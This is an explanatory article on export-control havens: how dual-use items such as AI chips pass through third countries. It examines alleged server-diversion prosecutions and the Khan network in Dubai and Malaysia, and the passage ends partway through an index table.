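# Export-control havens: how restricted dual-use technology passes through countries with weak controls

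## What is an export-control haven?

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Apart from weapons, they mostly cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers, navigation chips and the processors used to train AI models. A government that wants to keep such an item out of Russia, Iran or China can stop its own exporters from selling it there, but it has much less control over the item once it has been lawfully exported to a third country.

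A hub is any third country that handles a great deal of the trade in dual-use technology, whatever its laws. An export-control haven is a hub whose law, enforcement or policy lets restricted items reach buyers the controls are meant to exclude.

### Lists, licenses and promises

Most of the system rests on lists. The EU's common list has ten categories, running from nuclear materials to aerospace, and an exporter needs a license (permission for a particular export) for anything that fits an entry. The entries are technical and they move. Factories cut and weld steel with infrared lasers, and until 19 November 2026 a single-mode laser of that kind, the type with the most tightly focused beam, needed a license above 1 kilowatt of continuous power. The next day the general threshold rose to 2 kilowatts, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). A 1.5-kilowatt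 laser with a broad spectrum was a licensed item on the Thursday and an ordinary machine on the Friday. (Models with a very narrow spectrum still need a license above 500 watts.)

By contrast, the same update tightened controls on AI chips. The EU measures these chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the operation. The H100, a data-center chip from the US designer Nvidia, does roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, far above the EU threshold of 6,000. Since 20 November, a data-center chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 also needs a license if its performance density reaches 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's advanced logic dies. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and a die area of 400 square millimeters has a density of 6.0 and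 needs a license. With the same TPP and 500 square millimeters, the density is 4.8 and this entry does not apply.

Export controls depend on the destination as much as the item. EU exporters can send many listed goods to Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom and a few other countries under one standing authorization, but a shipment elsewhere generally needs its own license. Sanctions are a separate tool that forbids dealings with a country or person outright. The EU bans the sale of all its listed dual-use goods to Russia and keeps a further list for Russia alone, so the laser's removal from the common list in November does not by itself make it legal to sell there.

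An authority deciding on a license wants to know who will finally use the item (the end user) and for what (the end use), so the buyer supplies an end-user certificate. According to *Illicit technology transfers to countries of concern*, an analysis from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, the certificate includes the recipient's name, address and country, the intended use, and a declaration that the recipient does not mean to pass the goods to anyone else. People forge these certificates, and even a genuine one is only as reliable as the checks on it.

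Catch-all clauses let authorities require a license for any unlisted item if the importer, the destination or a possible new use looks suspicious. If the licensing office learns that the buyer of the 1.5-kilowatt laser makes missile casings, it can still step in. This power is important because the supply chains behind Russian and Iranian weapons include many unlisted parts, such as microchips designed for smartphones and laptops. But the Elcano Royal Institute points out that legislators designed catch-alls for exceptional cases, and that frequent use leaves companies unsure what they may sell. Officials also need a reason for suspicion before they can use a catch-all.

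### What other states have agreed to enforce

Suppose a German firm sells a licensed laser to a dealer in a third country. Once the laser has cleared customs, officials there apply their own law, not German law. If their law requires no license for re-export (sending an item on from the country that imported it), a dealer who ships the laser to Russia may have broken a promise to the supplier, and perhaps a European law, but has committed no offense at home. The Elcano paper counts fewer than 40 states that are willing to impose restrictive measures of their own. According to the paper, the other 150 or so officially enforce only measures adopted by the UN Security Council.

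Two international instruments narrow this gap. The better known is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that began work in 1996 as the successor to the Western bloc's Cold War export-control committee. Its 42 members agree on lists of munitions and dual-use goods, and each undertakes to control the listed items through its own laws. Every six months, members tell one another about their arms transfers, and about certain dual-use goods they have sold or refused to sell to non-members. They do not promise to refuse the same customers. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page calls the decision to allow or deny a transfer "the sole responsibility of each Participating State".

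Russia, Türkiye and India are members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but China, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Brazil are not. That alone doesn't prove their laws are weak, since a non-member can copy the control lists into its own statutes. Under an older Wassenaar text, a candidate must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, adhere to the relevant non-proliferation treaties, and already maintain "fully effective export controls". The states whose controls most need improving therefore don't qualify. Every existing member must also agree to admit a new one. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) quotes a 2025 document in which the Montenegrin government complained that Russia had been obstructing new members for some time. Montenegro was a disappointed applicant,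 but its account fits what has happened to the lists.

Additions to the lists also need consensus. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes the failure of several proposed entries to a Russian veto, and reports that a growing number of states and the EU have adopted those controls on their own. Members still updated the lists again in 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), and the relaxed laser thresholds came from agreed changes of this kind. Eugene Lim, a trade lawyer at a Singapore firm, therefore goes too far when he concludes in the Hinrich Foundation's *Two (maybe three) things transshipment ports need to know* (2025) that the veto leaves Wassenaar "effectively" moribund. The deadlock is over newer technology. The EU's entries for high-performance chips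 rest on commitments that its member states accepted outside the consensus, so a country that copies only the agreed Wassenaar list does not get them.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* covers the states that Wassenaar leaves out. The Council adopted it in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding on every member. It requires each state to have and enforce controls on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, to establish end-user controls, and to punish violations. On a quick reading, these requirements would eliminate havens.

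The duty covers only items that could be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for the missiles and drones specially designed to deliver them. It does not cover a navigation chip for a conventional artillery rocket, and it would be hard to apply to an AI chip that a company buys to train a commercial model. The Council named no items but called on states to develop control lists "when necessary". UNICRI's *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024), a guide from the UN's crime and justice research institute, suggests the Wassenaar list as one of several sources a state might borrow from. A government can therefore pass a respectable export-control act, report it to the committee that oversees the resolution, and still have no rule that covers the laser or the chip.

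### How American rules follow the goods

The United States has answered this by attaching its controls to the item as well as to the exporter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use controls, sets out the reach of its regulations in *Part 734*. All goods of US origin are subject to the regulations, wherever in the world they are. Shipping such an item from one foreign country to another counts as a re-export, and giving it a new end user inside the same country counts as a transfer; either can require a US license. A shipment that passes through one country on its way to a second counts as an export to the second. Obeying every local law is no defense for violating the US rules. However, most items subject to the regulations need no license for most destinations.

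Foreign-made goods can also come under US rules in two other ways. One is by containing more than a set share of American content, known as the *de minimis* threshold. For example, a $100,000 laser-cutting machine built in South Korea might contain $20,000 of American parts. The threshold is 25 percent for buyers in most of the world, so the US rules wouldn't apply, but it is 10 percent for buyers in Iran or North Korea, which would give BIS jurisdiction over the whole machine. Only controlled content counts. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, that broadly means American parts that would themselves need a license or a license exception for the final destination, so the same machine's American share can vary with the buyer. Some items have no threshold. Certain chipmaking tools bound for China come under the rules, with some exclusions, if they contain a single listed American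 integrated circuit.

The other route is the foreign direct product rule, which can apply to an item with no American parts. The item must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. The destination, end user or end use must also fall within the rule. AI chips made in Taiwan easily meet the first condition because advanced chip factories there depend on American tools and design software. The second condition depends on the version of the rule. In the Russia version, it is met if the seller knows that the item is going to Russia or Belarus, or into certain goods produced there. In the versions tied to the Entity List (the US list of foreign parties to which exports need a license, usually refused), it is met if one of certain listed companies is buying, receiving or using the item.

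In theory this makes the third country's law nearly irrelevant, but American officials still need that country's cooperation. They can prosecute or penalize those within their reach and cut off supplies to others, but when they inspect goods abroad they are to comply with the host government's laws as far as possible. Many traders have also never heard of the rules, and in Lim's experience awareness is low outside government agencies and the compliance departments of multinationals. He adds that China now has its own extraterritorial controls, which fewer people understand, so a port in Asia may face conflicting American and Chinese rules.

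### Three ways to be a haven

Restricted goods can leave a hub for a barred buyer because no local law forbids it. The country may have no export-control statute, or its statute may omit the item or cover exports of domestically made goods but not re-exports. The United Arab Emirates had no general export-control law until 2007. By then, the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, had already used Dubai as a base. Rich states with long experience of export controls can have similar gaps for new products. Before its 2025 update, the EU's common list had no entry for chips of very high computing performance, so a member state with no national entry of its own could control them only through the catch-all rules for unlisted items.

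Other countries have export-control laws, but officials do not apply them because they lack the staff, skill or will. Kazakhstan, for example, reported to the UN that it has a 2007 act covering re-export, transit, end-user controls and transfers to third parties (United Nations, 2019). But Kazakhstan is in a customs union with Russia, and goods cross their long common border without routine customs checks, so officials have few natural occasions to apply the act. Western governments have complained since 2022 that restricted electronics reach Russia this way. The Kazakh government says it will not let its territory be used to evade sanctions. The report to the UN can't settle that dispute because it shows only that a law exists.

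A state may also have sound export-control laws and enforce them, but refuse to enforce other states' laws. Türkiye belongs to Wassenaar and so has undertaken to control the listed goods. It has not joined the Western sanctions on Russia and says that only UN sanctions bind it. Washington and Brussels see this as a gap in controls, while Ankara sees it as an ordinary exercise of sovereignty. Neither Wassenaar nor Resolution 1540 requires a state to enforce other states' sanctions.

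The Elcano paper gives four reasons why states do not apply other states' measures, which match these gaps fairly well. Some governments lack legal tools to control sensitive goods that are not on any list. Some lack the technical means to enforce the controls they have. Many do not regard measures beyond the Security Council's as legitimate. Some depend on a sanctioned country for arms, technology or energy, so cutting it off would endanger their own security. A model statute and a training course would help only with the first two problems.

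It can be hard to tell whether a government is unwilling or unable to enforce export controls, because restricted goods get through either way. One clue is how it treats offenses against its own law. A state that rejects American license rules on principle but prosecutes a trader who lied on a customs form is unwilling to enforce another country's rules. If it never prosecutes false customs forms either, principle is probably not the explanation.

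### Substitutes, and lawful trade

Diversion means that an item reaches an end user or end use other than the one on the declaration or license. A country that makes and sells its own version is not diverting anything. If a Chinese firm designs and builds a cutting laser and exports it to Russia, no controlled laser has been diverted, and better policing of ports in Dubai or Singapore would not stop the sale. The Elcano paper likewise distinguishes new producers entering the market from the clandestine trade that has grown alongside them.

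Some cases are hard to classify. A genuine end user may take an imported machine apart, copy it and sell the copy to a client the original exporter never hears of. A Western company's factory in a third country may have the parent's technology without being subject to the parent's export rules. Under the US foreign direct product rule, a laser built in China with certain American technology may be subject to US regulations when it is exported to Russia. If so, the United States regards the sale as a violation, even though no American product entered China.

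Calling a country a haven is therefore a judgment that depends on whose controls are used as the standard. Governments disagree about which transfers are dangerous. The Elcano paper notes that Russia, Iran and North Korea regard the supply chains that equip their armed forces as stabilizing. The judgment also depends on the goods and the date, because a country can be strict about centrifuge parts and lax about processors, or close a gap in the year after a scandal.

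Most goods that pass through a hub need no license from any country. Ships and distributors use hubs because they are convenient, and transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate port on the way to somewhere else, is usually lawful. Even selling unlisted electronics to a sanctioned country may be legal where the sale takes place.

American policy now makes some of these distinctions explicitly. Since 19 November 2026, sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, has required a US license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives diversion risk as the stated reason. The United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved parties, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).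 In the other five countries, a qualifying buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States needs no such license if the seller reports the deal, but other buyers need one even though the same local law applies to them.

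## How does a restricted shipment pass through a third country?

Until November 2026, an American company could send advanced AI servers to Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore without a license, as long as they were not going on to a barred destination. US prosecutors say smugglers exploited this. In March 2026 they charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and two associates with conspiring to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion of them. In October prosecutors charged Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. One of the Super Micro defendants has pleaded guilty, but the other allegations in both cases have not been proven.

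### Finding a buyer the seller can accept

A diversion begins when a buyer wants goods that the seller is not allowed to supply. Fortune (2025) reports that the United States has required a license to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If no license is granted, a Chinese buyer needs someone else to place the order, often a front company, which buys in its own name for a hidden buyer.

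The supplier is the first party that could stop the sale. It has the buyer's name, address and purchase order, and checking them would expose some front companies. Hao Global, a company in Sugar Land, Texas, had been inactive for nearly ten years when its owner, Alan Hsu, started buying Nvidia chips from a North Carolina supplier in October 2024. It operated from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, and Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a license. By May 2025 he had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth. Hsu and the company have pleaded guilty. In a Florida case, prosecutors say the buyer was Janford Realtor, a firm that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

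The intermediary can also be the exporter's own subsidiary, which is harder to doubt because the exporter is dealing with its own staff. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million of its products to China through a Korean subsidiary (Fortune, 2026).

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case call the intermediary only "Company-1". Bloomberg identified it as OBON Corp, a Bangkok firm, and named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. OBON had been a public partner of Thailand's national AI strategy, according to The Next Web's *The Thai end of the Supermicro chip-smuggling case has a name* (2026), so a large order from it would have looked reasonable.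 The indictment names neither company, and Quartz (2026) reports that US authorities have not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. Alibaba told Reuters that it has no business ties to Super Micro or OBON and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Reuters could not immediately reach OBON.

### An order with a false end user

Of the three defendants, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with other brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives at Company-1 to order servers as if for their own firm. Because Super Micro had to approve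 the sales internally, the defendants and the executives allegedly prepared false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

Super Micro's compliance team, which applies export rules to the company's own sales, could have refused the orders. It became suspicious as they grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to NonProArchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. A compliance team judges a distant customer largely from documents and from what its colleagues in sales report, and if the prosecutors are right, those colleagues were helping to falsify the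 documents.

Prosecutors say that Lui and his co-conspirators gave US manufacturers false papers about where the servers were going, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Nobody has alleged that Lui had help inside a manufacturer. In a separate case, the Department of Justice alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies as the purported purchasers. One of them ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, of which 600 contained a controlled chip. A manufacturer can check such a claim by contacting the named company, but this would have achieved little with Company-1, whose executives were allegedly part of the scheme.

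### Leaving the United States

Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. The transactions looked like a manufacturer moving stock between its own sites and selling it to a customer in the region. The sale would have needed no license if the end-user records had been true, so no licensing officer examined it.

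However, US license requirements depend on the final destination rather than the transit country. If the defendants knew that the servers were going to China, they needed a license when the servers left the United States, whatever the paperwork said. According to the Department of Justice, neither they nor Super Micro had one.

Customs officers at the point of departure could also have stopped the goods, but they mostly have the exporter's declaration to go on. In Lui's case the papers named Malaysia or Singapore, and EconoTimes reports that they appeared valid when the servers left. Officers have a better chance when the exporter also lies about the contents. Hsu shipped Nvidia chips under descriptions such as "adapter modules", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Commerce Department agents stopped one shipment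 of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025.

Prosecutors in a related Houston case allege that workers in US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. An undercover agent watched the relabeling at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. An unknown brand on such expensive hardware is a warning sign for both freight handlers and inspectors.

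Under the license requirement that took effect in November 2026, a BIS officer would see an order like Company-1's before it shipped and could ask where the servers would run.

### Repacking and re-export

Company-1 allegedly had a logistics company move the servers from Super Micro's packaging into unmarked boxes, which then went to China. The logistics company may have been the outsider best placed to notice the diversion. It handled the goods and presumably had a delivery address in China. It was also told to remove the maker's packaging, which a firm sending equipment to its own data center would have little reason to request.

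Customs officers in the hub see the export declaration next and can check whether it describes the cargo honestly. In October 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport seized 30 servers containing advanced AI chips, worth about $12 million, that had been declared as electronic components for re-export to another Asian country. Outlook India reports that officials linked the shipment to a suspected syndicate behind five such attempts, including a consignment of 72 servers seized in June. Officials have not disclosed the October shipment's origin or destination, so it can't be tied to Lui or to anyone else facing American charges.

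A false description like this is usually an offense in the country where the exporter makes it, whatever American law requires. Similarly, Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but its police have charged people with deceiving server suppliers about the end user. The last officials to see the goods are Chinese customs officers, who have no reason to turn the goods away because of an American rule.

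### Showing the goods to an inspector

The seller and the US government can both ask to see the equipment after delivery. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team audited Company-1 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working "dummy" replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. They say the defendants staged thousands of dummies in all.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection. The day before, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Prosecutors say Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the law firm representing the buyer.

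An inspector who compared the stickers with Super Micro's sales records would presumably have found that they matched. It was stranger that the servers were still in a warehouse, because a company that buys AI servers to sell computing power earns nothing from them until they are running.

### Could the buyer have used what it bought?

US officials argue that Nvidia should have spotted the problem much earlier. OBON's purchases would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, which they say it did not have, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers in operation, so a new project of that size would have attracted attention.

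The 100-megawatt figure is plausible. One order in the Lui indictment was for 27 servers containing H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or roughly $281,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 8,900 servers. A typical server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts, so 8,900 of them would need about 89 megawatts before cooling. This check is rough because some of the servers sold to Company-1 contained Nvidia's newer B200, which costs more and uses more power.

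An Nvidia spokesperson rejected the officials' argument, saying "A startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America". The spokesperson added that a young company can borrow against servers and that having them can help it obtain data-center space. Nvidia says it has followed the rules, and nobody has accused it of aiding smuggling.

Nvidia's point explains why a startup might order servers before it has a building, but it is less convincing for a customer that kept buying through 2024 and 2025, when the site should have been under construction and a utility should have been connecting it. The alleged false leases suggest that the people involved expected questions about capacity. A seller that asked only the buyer would have been shown those leases, but the landlord or the power company could have contradicted them. It is also unclear how much Nvidia knew about OBON,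 since Super Micro made the sale.

Daniel Remler, who used to lead AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg that he never got a straight answer about how so many chips could be going to Southeast Asia if they were not serving customers in China. His suspicion about the region is reasonable, but the total number of chips shipped there can't show which buyer is lying.

### The Lui indictment, and the money

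The scheme that prosecutors attribute to Lui was smaller and simpler, and ran from 2023 to 2024. In the order for 27 servers, for example, Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, allegedly bought the servers from a US manufacturer and sent them to Kuala Lumpur, and they then went to a buyer based in China.

Twenty-seven servers would draw only about a quarter of a megawatt, which many existing data centers could supply, so the test that officials wanted Nvidia to apply to OBON would have revealed nothing about this order. The test is more useful when applied to combined orders. At the same price, $300 million would buy about 40 such orders, or more than 1,000 servers drawing over 10 megawatts. But Lui allegedly dealt with more than one manufacturer, and each would have known only about its own sales.

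Lui's bank was better placed to notice a problem. Lui received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, according to the indictment as reported in Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*. Shipping companies normally earn money by carrying goods, so a bank that sees two of them send a hardware dealer that much has reason to ask whose money it is. The payments to Hsu's company, Hao Global, looked similar. It had almost no assets, yet it received more than $50 million by wire from companies and people tied to China, including a Hong Kong logistics company.

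In the Super Micro case, the payments passed through financial institutions in New York, which would have seen an Asian technology company paying an American server maker, an ordinary transaction. Payment records can still be more revealing than shipping papers, because an exporter can write any end user on a form, while a payment has to come from an actual account. But a bank does not see the goods and may not know that they need a license.

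An FBI official says in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) that Lui allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. News accounts of the charges refer mostly to buyers in China, who could be private companies.

### Where the two cases stand

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask, EconoTimes reports. He is under home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027.

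Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026, but on 1 December EconoTimes reported that he is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large, according to prosecutors. Sun has pleaded guilty, but the government still has to prove its case against Liaw and Chang.

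Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has said that the people involved deceived the company. After an independent review, Super Micro said in August that its current senior management had not known about the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

Federal agents arrested Lui on 1 October 2026, and he was arraigned the same day. He faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, outbound smuggling and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Together they carry a maximum of 50 years in prison, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because they thought he might flee. The charges remain allegations.

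### Why nobody sees the whole route

Much of the information in the paperwork for these cases was true. Company-1 did buy the servers, and Lui's shipment did go to Kuala Lumpur. The alleged lies were mostly about what would happen to the goods afterward, in a country where the officials reading the papers had no authority. An end-user statement is a promise about the future, so when the goods leave, an officer can judge only whether it is plausible.

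Comparing two records from different places would often have exposed the diversion. Super Micro's sales file listed Company-1 as the end user, while an honest re-export declaration would have shown the same equipment leaving for China. Lui's order named one set of parties, but his bank statement showed money from two shipping companies. But a manufacturer does not normally see its customer's customs filings, a customs officer in the hub does not see the assurances given to an American seller, and a bank may see neither. Each would also need a reason to ask for the records it lacks.

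Only the people running the route knew all of it. Prosecutors say that the Super Micro defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to keep the compliance team from finding out. According to prosecutors, by the time investigators pieced the route together, about $510 million of servers had gone to China in roughly three weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

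## Why do some countries become hubs, and is weak law the reason?

The alleged routes in the chip cases ran through Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore, though almost any country with a cargo airport could have been used. The usual explanation for such choices is that traffickers look for weak controls. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, write that Iran, North Korea and others often base their buying in "safe haven" countries, which have less effective controls but trade with technology suppliers such as the United States and Germany. Blackford (2005) gave a similar account of the A. Q. Khan network and faulted Malaysia and South Africa for not implementing export controls adequately.

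Weak law plausibly attracts traffickers, since they want to avoid arrest. But if it were the main reason countries become hubs, the countries with the worst controls should carry much of the illicit trade, and traffickers should leave when a country adopts a serious law. There isn't much evidence for either.

### The Khan network in Dubai and Malaysia

Khan copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch engineering company, and used them to build Pakistan's uranium enrichment program. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to concentrate the form of uranium that a bomb needs. A plant needs thousands of them, and many of their components look like ordinary precision parts. Khan bought components for Pakistan largely from European firms. From the late 1980s he and his associates also sold the technology, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya.

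The network used Dubai to meet customers and handle cargo and money. Khan's chief organizer there was Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan who ran a computer business. Malaysian police, who later questioned Tahir, reported that he had arranged to ship two containers of used centrifuge parts from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai in the mid-1990s. The Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, which the police said arrived in two briefcases and was kept in the apartment Khan used on his visits. The United Arab Emirates had no general export-control law at the time.

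Libya wanted far more centrifuges, about 10,000, so the network had to find factories. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a nuclear policy blog, draws on research by Sammy Salama and Lydia Hansell to list the places that supplied Libya's centrifuge technology: Pakistan, the UAE, Malaysia, South Korea, Switzerland, South Africa, Turkey and Singapore.

Malaysia became involved through Tahir's personal connections. He married a Malaysian woman in 1998 and became a director of a local investment company. Another director was the son of Abdullah Badawi, who became prime minister in 2003. The investment company controlled an engineering group, and in December 2001 one of the group's factories, Scomi Precision Engineering, took an order for 14 types of component from a firm in Dubai. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, supervised the work. The factory shipped the parts to Dubai in four consignments between December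 2002 and August 2003.

Scomi said it believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the police accepted this. Still, the factory probably had the best chance to notice something wrong, because it had the drawings and its engineers could have asked what piece of oil equipment the parts belonged to. The police said Tinner took his computer's hard disk when he left.

Much later, a check succeeded because American and British intelligence agencies already knew about the cargo. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* recounts that on 4 October 2003 the German-flagged ship BBC China, carrying goods loaded in Dubai to Libya, made an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto. Inspectors removed the centrifuge parts. In December, Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons program.

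Malaysia had no comprehensive export-control statute when the affair became public. It detained Tahir without trial under a security law from 2004 to 2008 and passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010.

Two of the network's main bases lacked export-control laws, which fits the usual explanation. But Tahir was already in Dubai selling computers, and marriage took him to Kuala Lumpur. Nothing in the police account suggests that he compared countries' laws and chose the weakest. The network also found suppliers in South Korea, Switzerland, South Africa and Turkey, all of which were members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinates nuclear export rules.

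According to a study of the network's geography, the pattern depends on the organizer's resources. An organizer with state backing can avoid setting up in hostile countries or relying on commercial carriers, and his operation often spreads over a wide area. One without it needs ordinary shipping firms, banks and a friendly local environment, so his operation tends to cluster in a few convenient places. Khan could use the Pakistani state when he bought for Pakistan, but the Libyan business depended much more on commercial freight, which Dubai handled very well.

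### Iranian buyers and North Korean sellers

In a 2018 study of Malaysia, Daniel Salisbury, a researcher on illicit procurement, compared the Khan case with two later ones and found that the country served a different purpose in each. Khan's associates had goods made there, Iranian networks bought goods through it, and North Korea used it both to sell goods and to obtain them.

In 2008 US authorities charged a Malaysian man and two Malaysian firms over illegal exports of controlled American goods to Iran, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and other weapons threats. In another case, US prosecutors said that an Iranian, Majid Kakavand, had ordered electronics through Evertop Services, a trading company in Kuala Lumpur, and sent them on to Iran. French police arrested him in Paris in 2009, but a French court refused to extradite him the next year, and no American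 court has tried the charges. A trading office has no factory that could use the parts, so a supplier can ask who will.

The North Korean case relied on a respectable Malaysian address and involved hardly any Malaysian cargo. A company called Glocom advertised military radios on a website, gave an address in Kuala Lumpur and exhibited at arms fairs in Malaysia. UN investigators concluded that North Koreans ran it. A shipment of its radios that another country intercepted in 2016 was going from China to Eritrea, so Malaysian customs had nothing to inspect. Anyone who looked up the companies behind the website could have found North Korean shareholders and directors. Reuters reported that a prominent member of Malaysia's ruling party was a director of one of the companies. In 2017 Malaysia said it was closing such firms.

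Glocom was still trading six years after Malaysia passed the Strategic Trade Act, which suggests that a new law does not by itself drive traffickers out. Poor enforcement may partly explain this. NTI says that Malaysia's control system was slow to get going and that transshipment controls had remained lax. Salisbury saw signs in all three cases that the government was reluctant or unable to act, though he notes that the evidence is far from complete. The authorities did little about the Iranian networks, and he found no evidence that they investigated Kay Marine, a boatbuilder, after the United States sanctioned it.

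The traffickers themselves showed little awareness of the rules or concern about them. Salisbury suggests two explanations. People who ignore regulation may be the ones who get caught, while the careful ones are still in business. Or Malaysia's weak controls may have been so obvious to everyone involved that nobody bothered to mention them. Both seem possible, and the cases don't provide enough evidence to choose between them.

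Malaysia also had attractions unrelated to export controls, including free trade zones, busy ports and capable engineering firms. In 2017 the World Bank ranked it 24th of 190 economies for ease of doing business, behind only Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan in its region. It ranked only 111th for starting a business, so cheap, quick company registration probably did not draw front companies there, although difficult registration need not deter a network that plans to stay for years.

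Malaysia was also on good terms with the buyers' governments. In November 2007, with UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear program already in force, a Malaysian minister said that the country would help Iran normalize its position in the world. The following year, Malaysian companies hoped to sell Iran more heat exchangers, pressure vessels and electrical goods. North Koreans could visit Malaysia without a visa until 2017. All of this was lawful, but it meant that a shipment to Tehran or a North Korean businessman in a Kuala Lumpur office would not have looked odd.

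Weak law does more to explain why these routes lasted than why they opened. Tahir's connection to Malaysia came through his marriage, which would presumably have happened even if Malaysia had passed its Act in 1995. But the Act might have given a Scomi manager a reason to ask about the parts, and it would have given prosecutors an offence to charge Tahir with.

### An index of control systems

To find out whether weak controls attract traffickers in general, researchers have to measure controls in more countries than Malaysia. Albright and Burkhard's group at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington has tried to do this since 2017. Their index scores 200 countries, territories and other entities out of 1,300 points.

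Albright and colleagues score countries on 104 indicators. Of these, 88 add points, nine subtract them, five give extra credit, and two are rounds of expert judgment that can move a score either way. The indicators fall under five headings. International commitment, mostly joining treaties and control regimes, is worth up to 100 points. Legislation and the ability to monitor and detect trade are worth 200 each. Enforcement and the ability to stop proliferation financing, meaning the payments behind the trade, are worth 400 each. A country can therefore have perfect laws and a perfect treaty record and still score only 300 of the 1,300 points.

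The team works from public documents, national reports to the UN and evaluations by the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. It checked laws against the original texts where it could and interviewed experts on more than 60 countries, but it did not visit all 200 or send out questionnaires. It chose the weights itself. This method mostly misses what intelligence agencies know about smuggling rings and whether customs officers actually open boxes. The indicators also mainly concern nuclear trade, so they are less informative about AI chips.

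The scores range from −188 for North Korea to 1,083 for France, with an average of 579. Below are the scores for the hubs that come up most often, with the United States for comparison.

| | Rank | Total (1,300) | Legislation (200) | Financing (400) | Enforcement (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 1,075 | 198 | 269 | 360 |
| Singapore | 5 | 1,041 | 192 | 265 | 348 |
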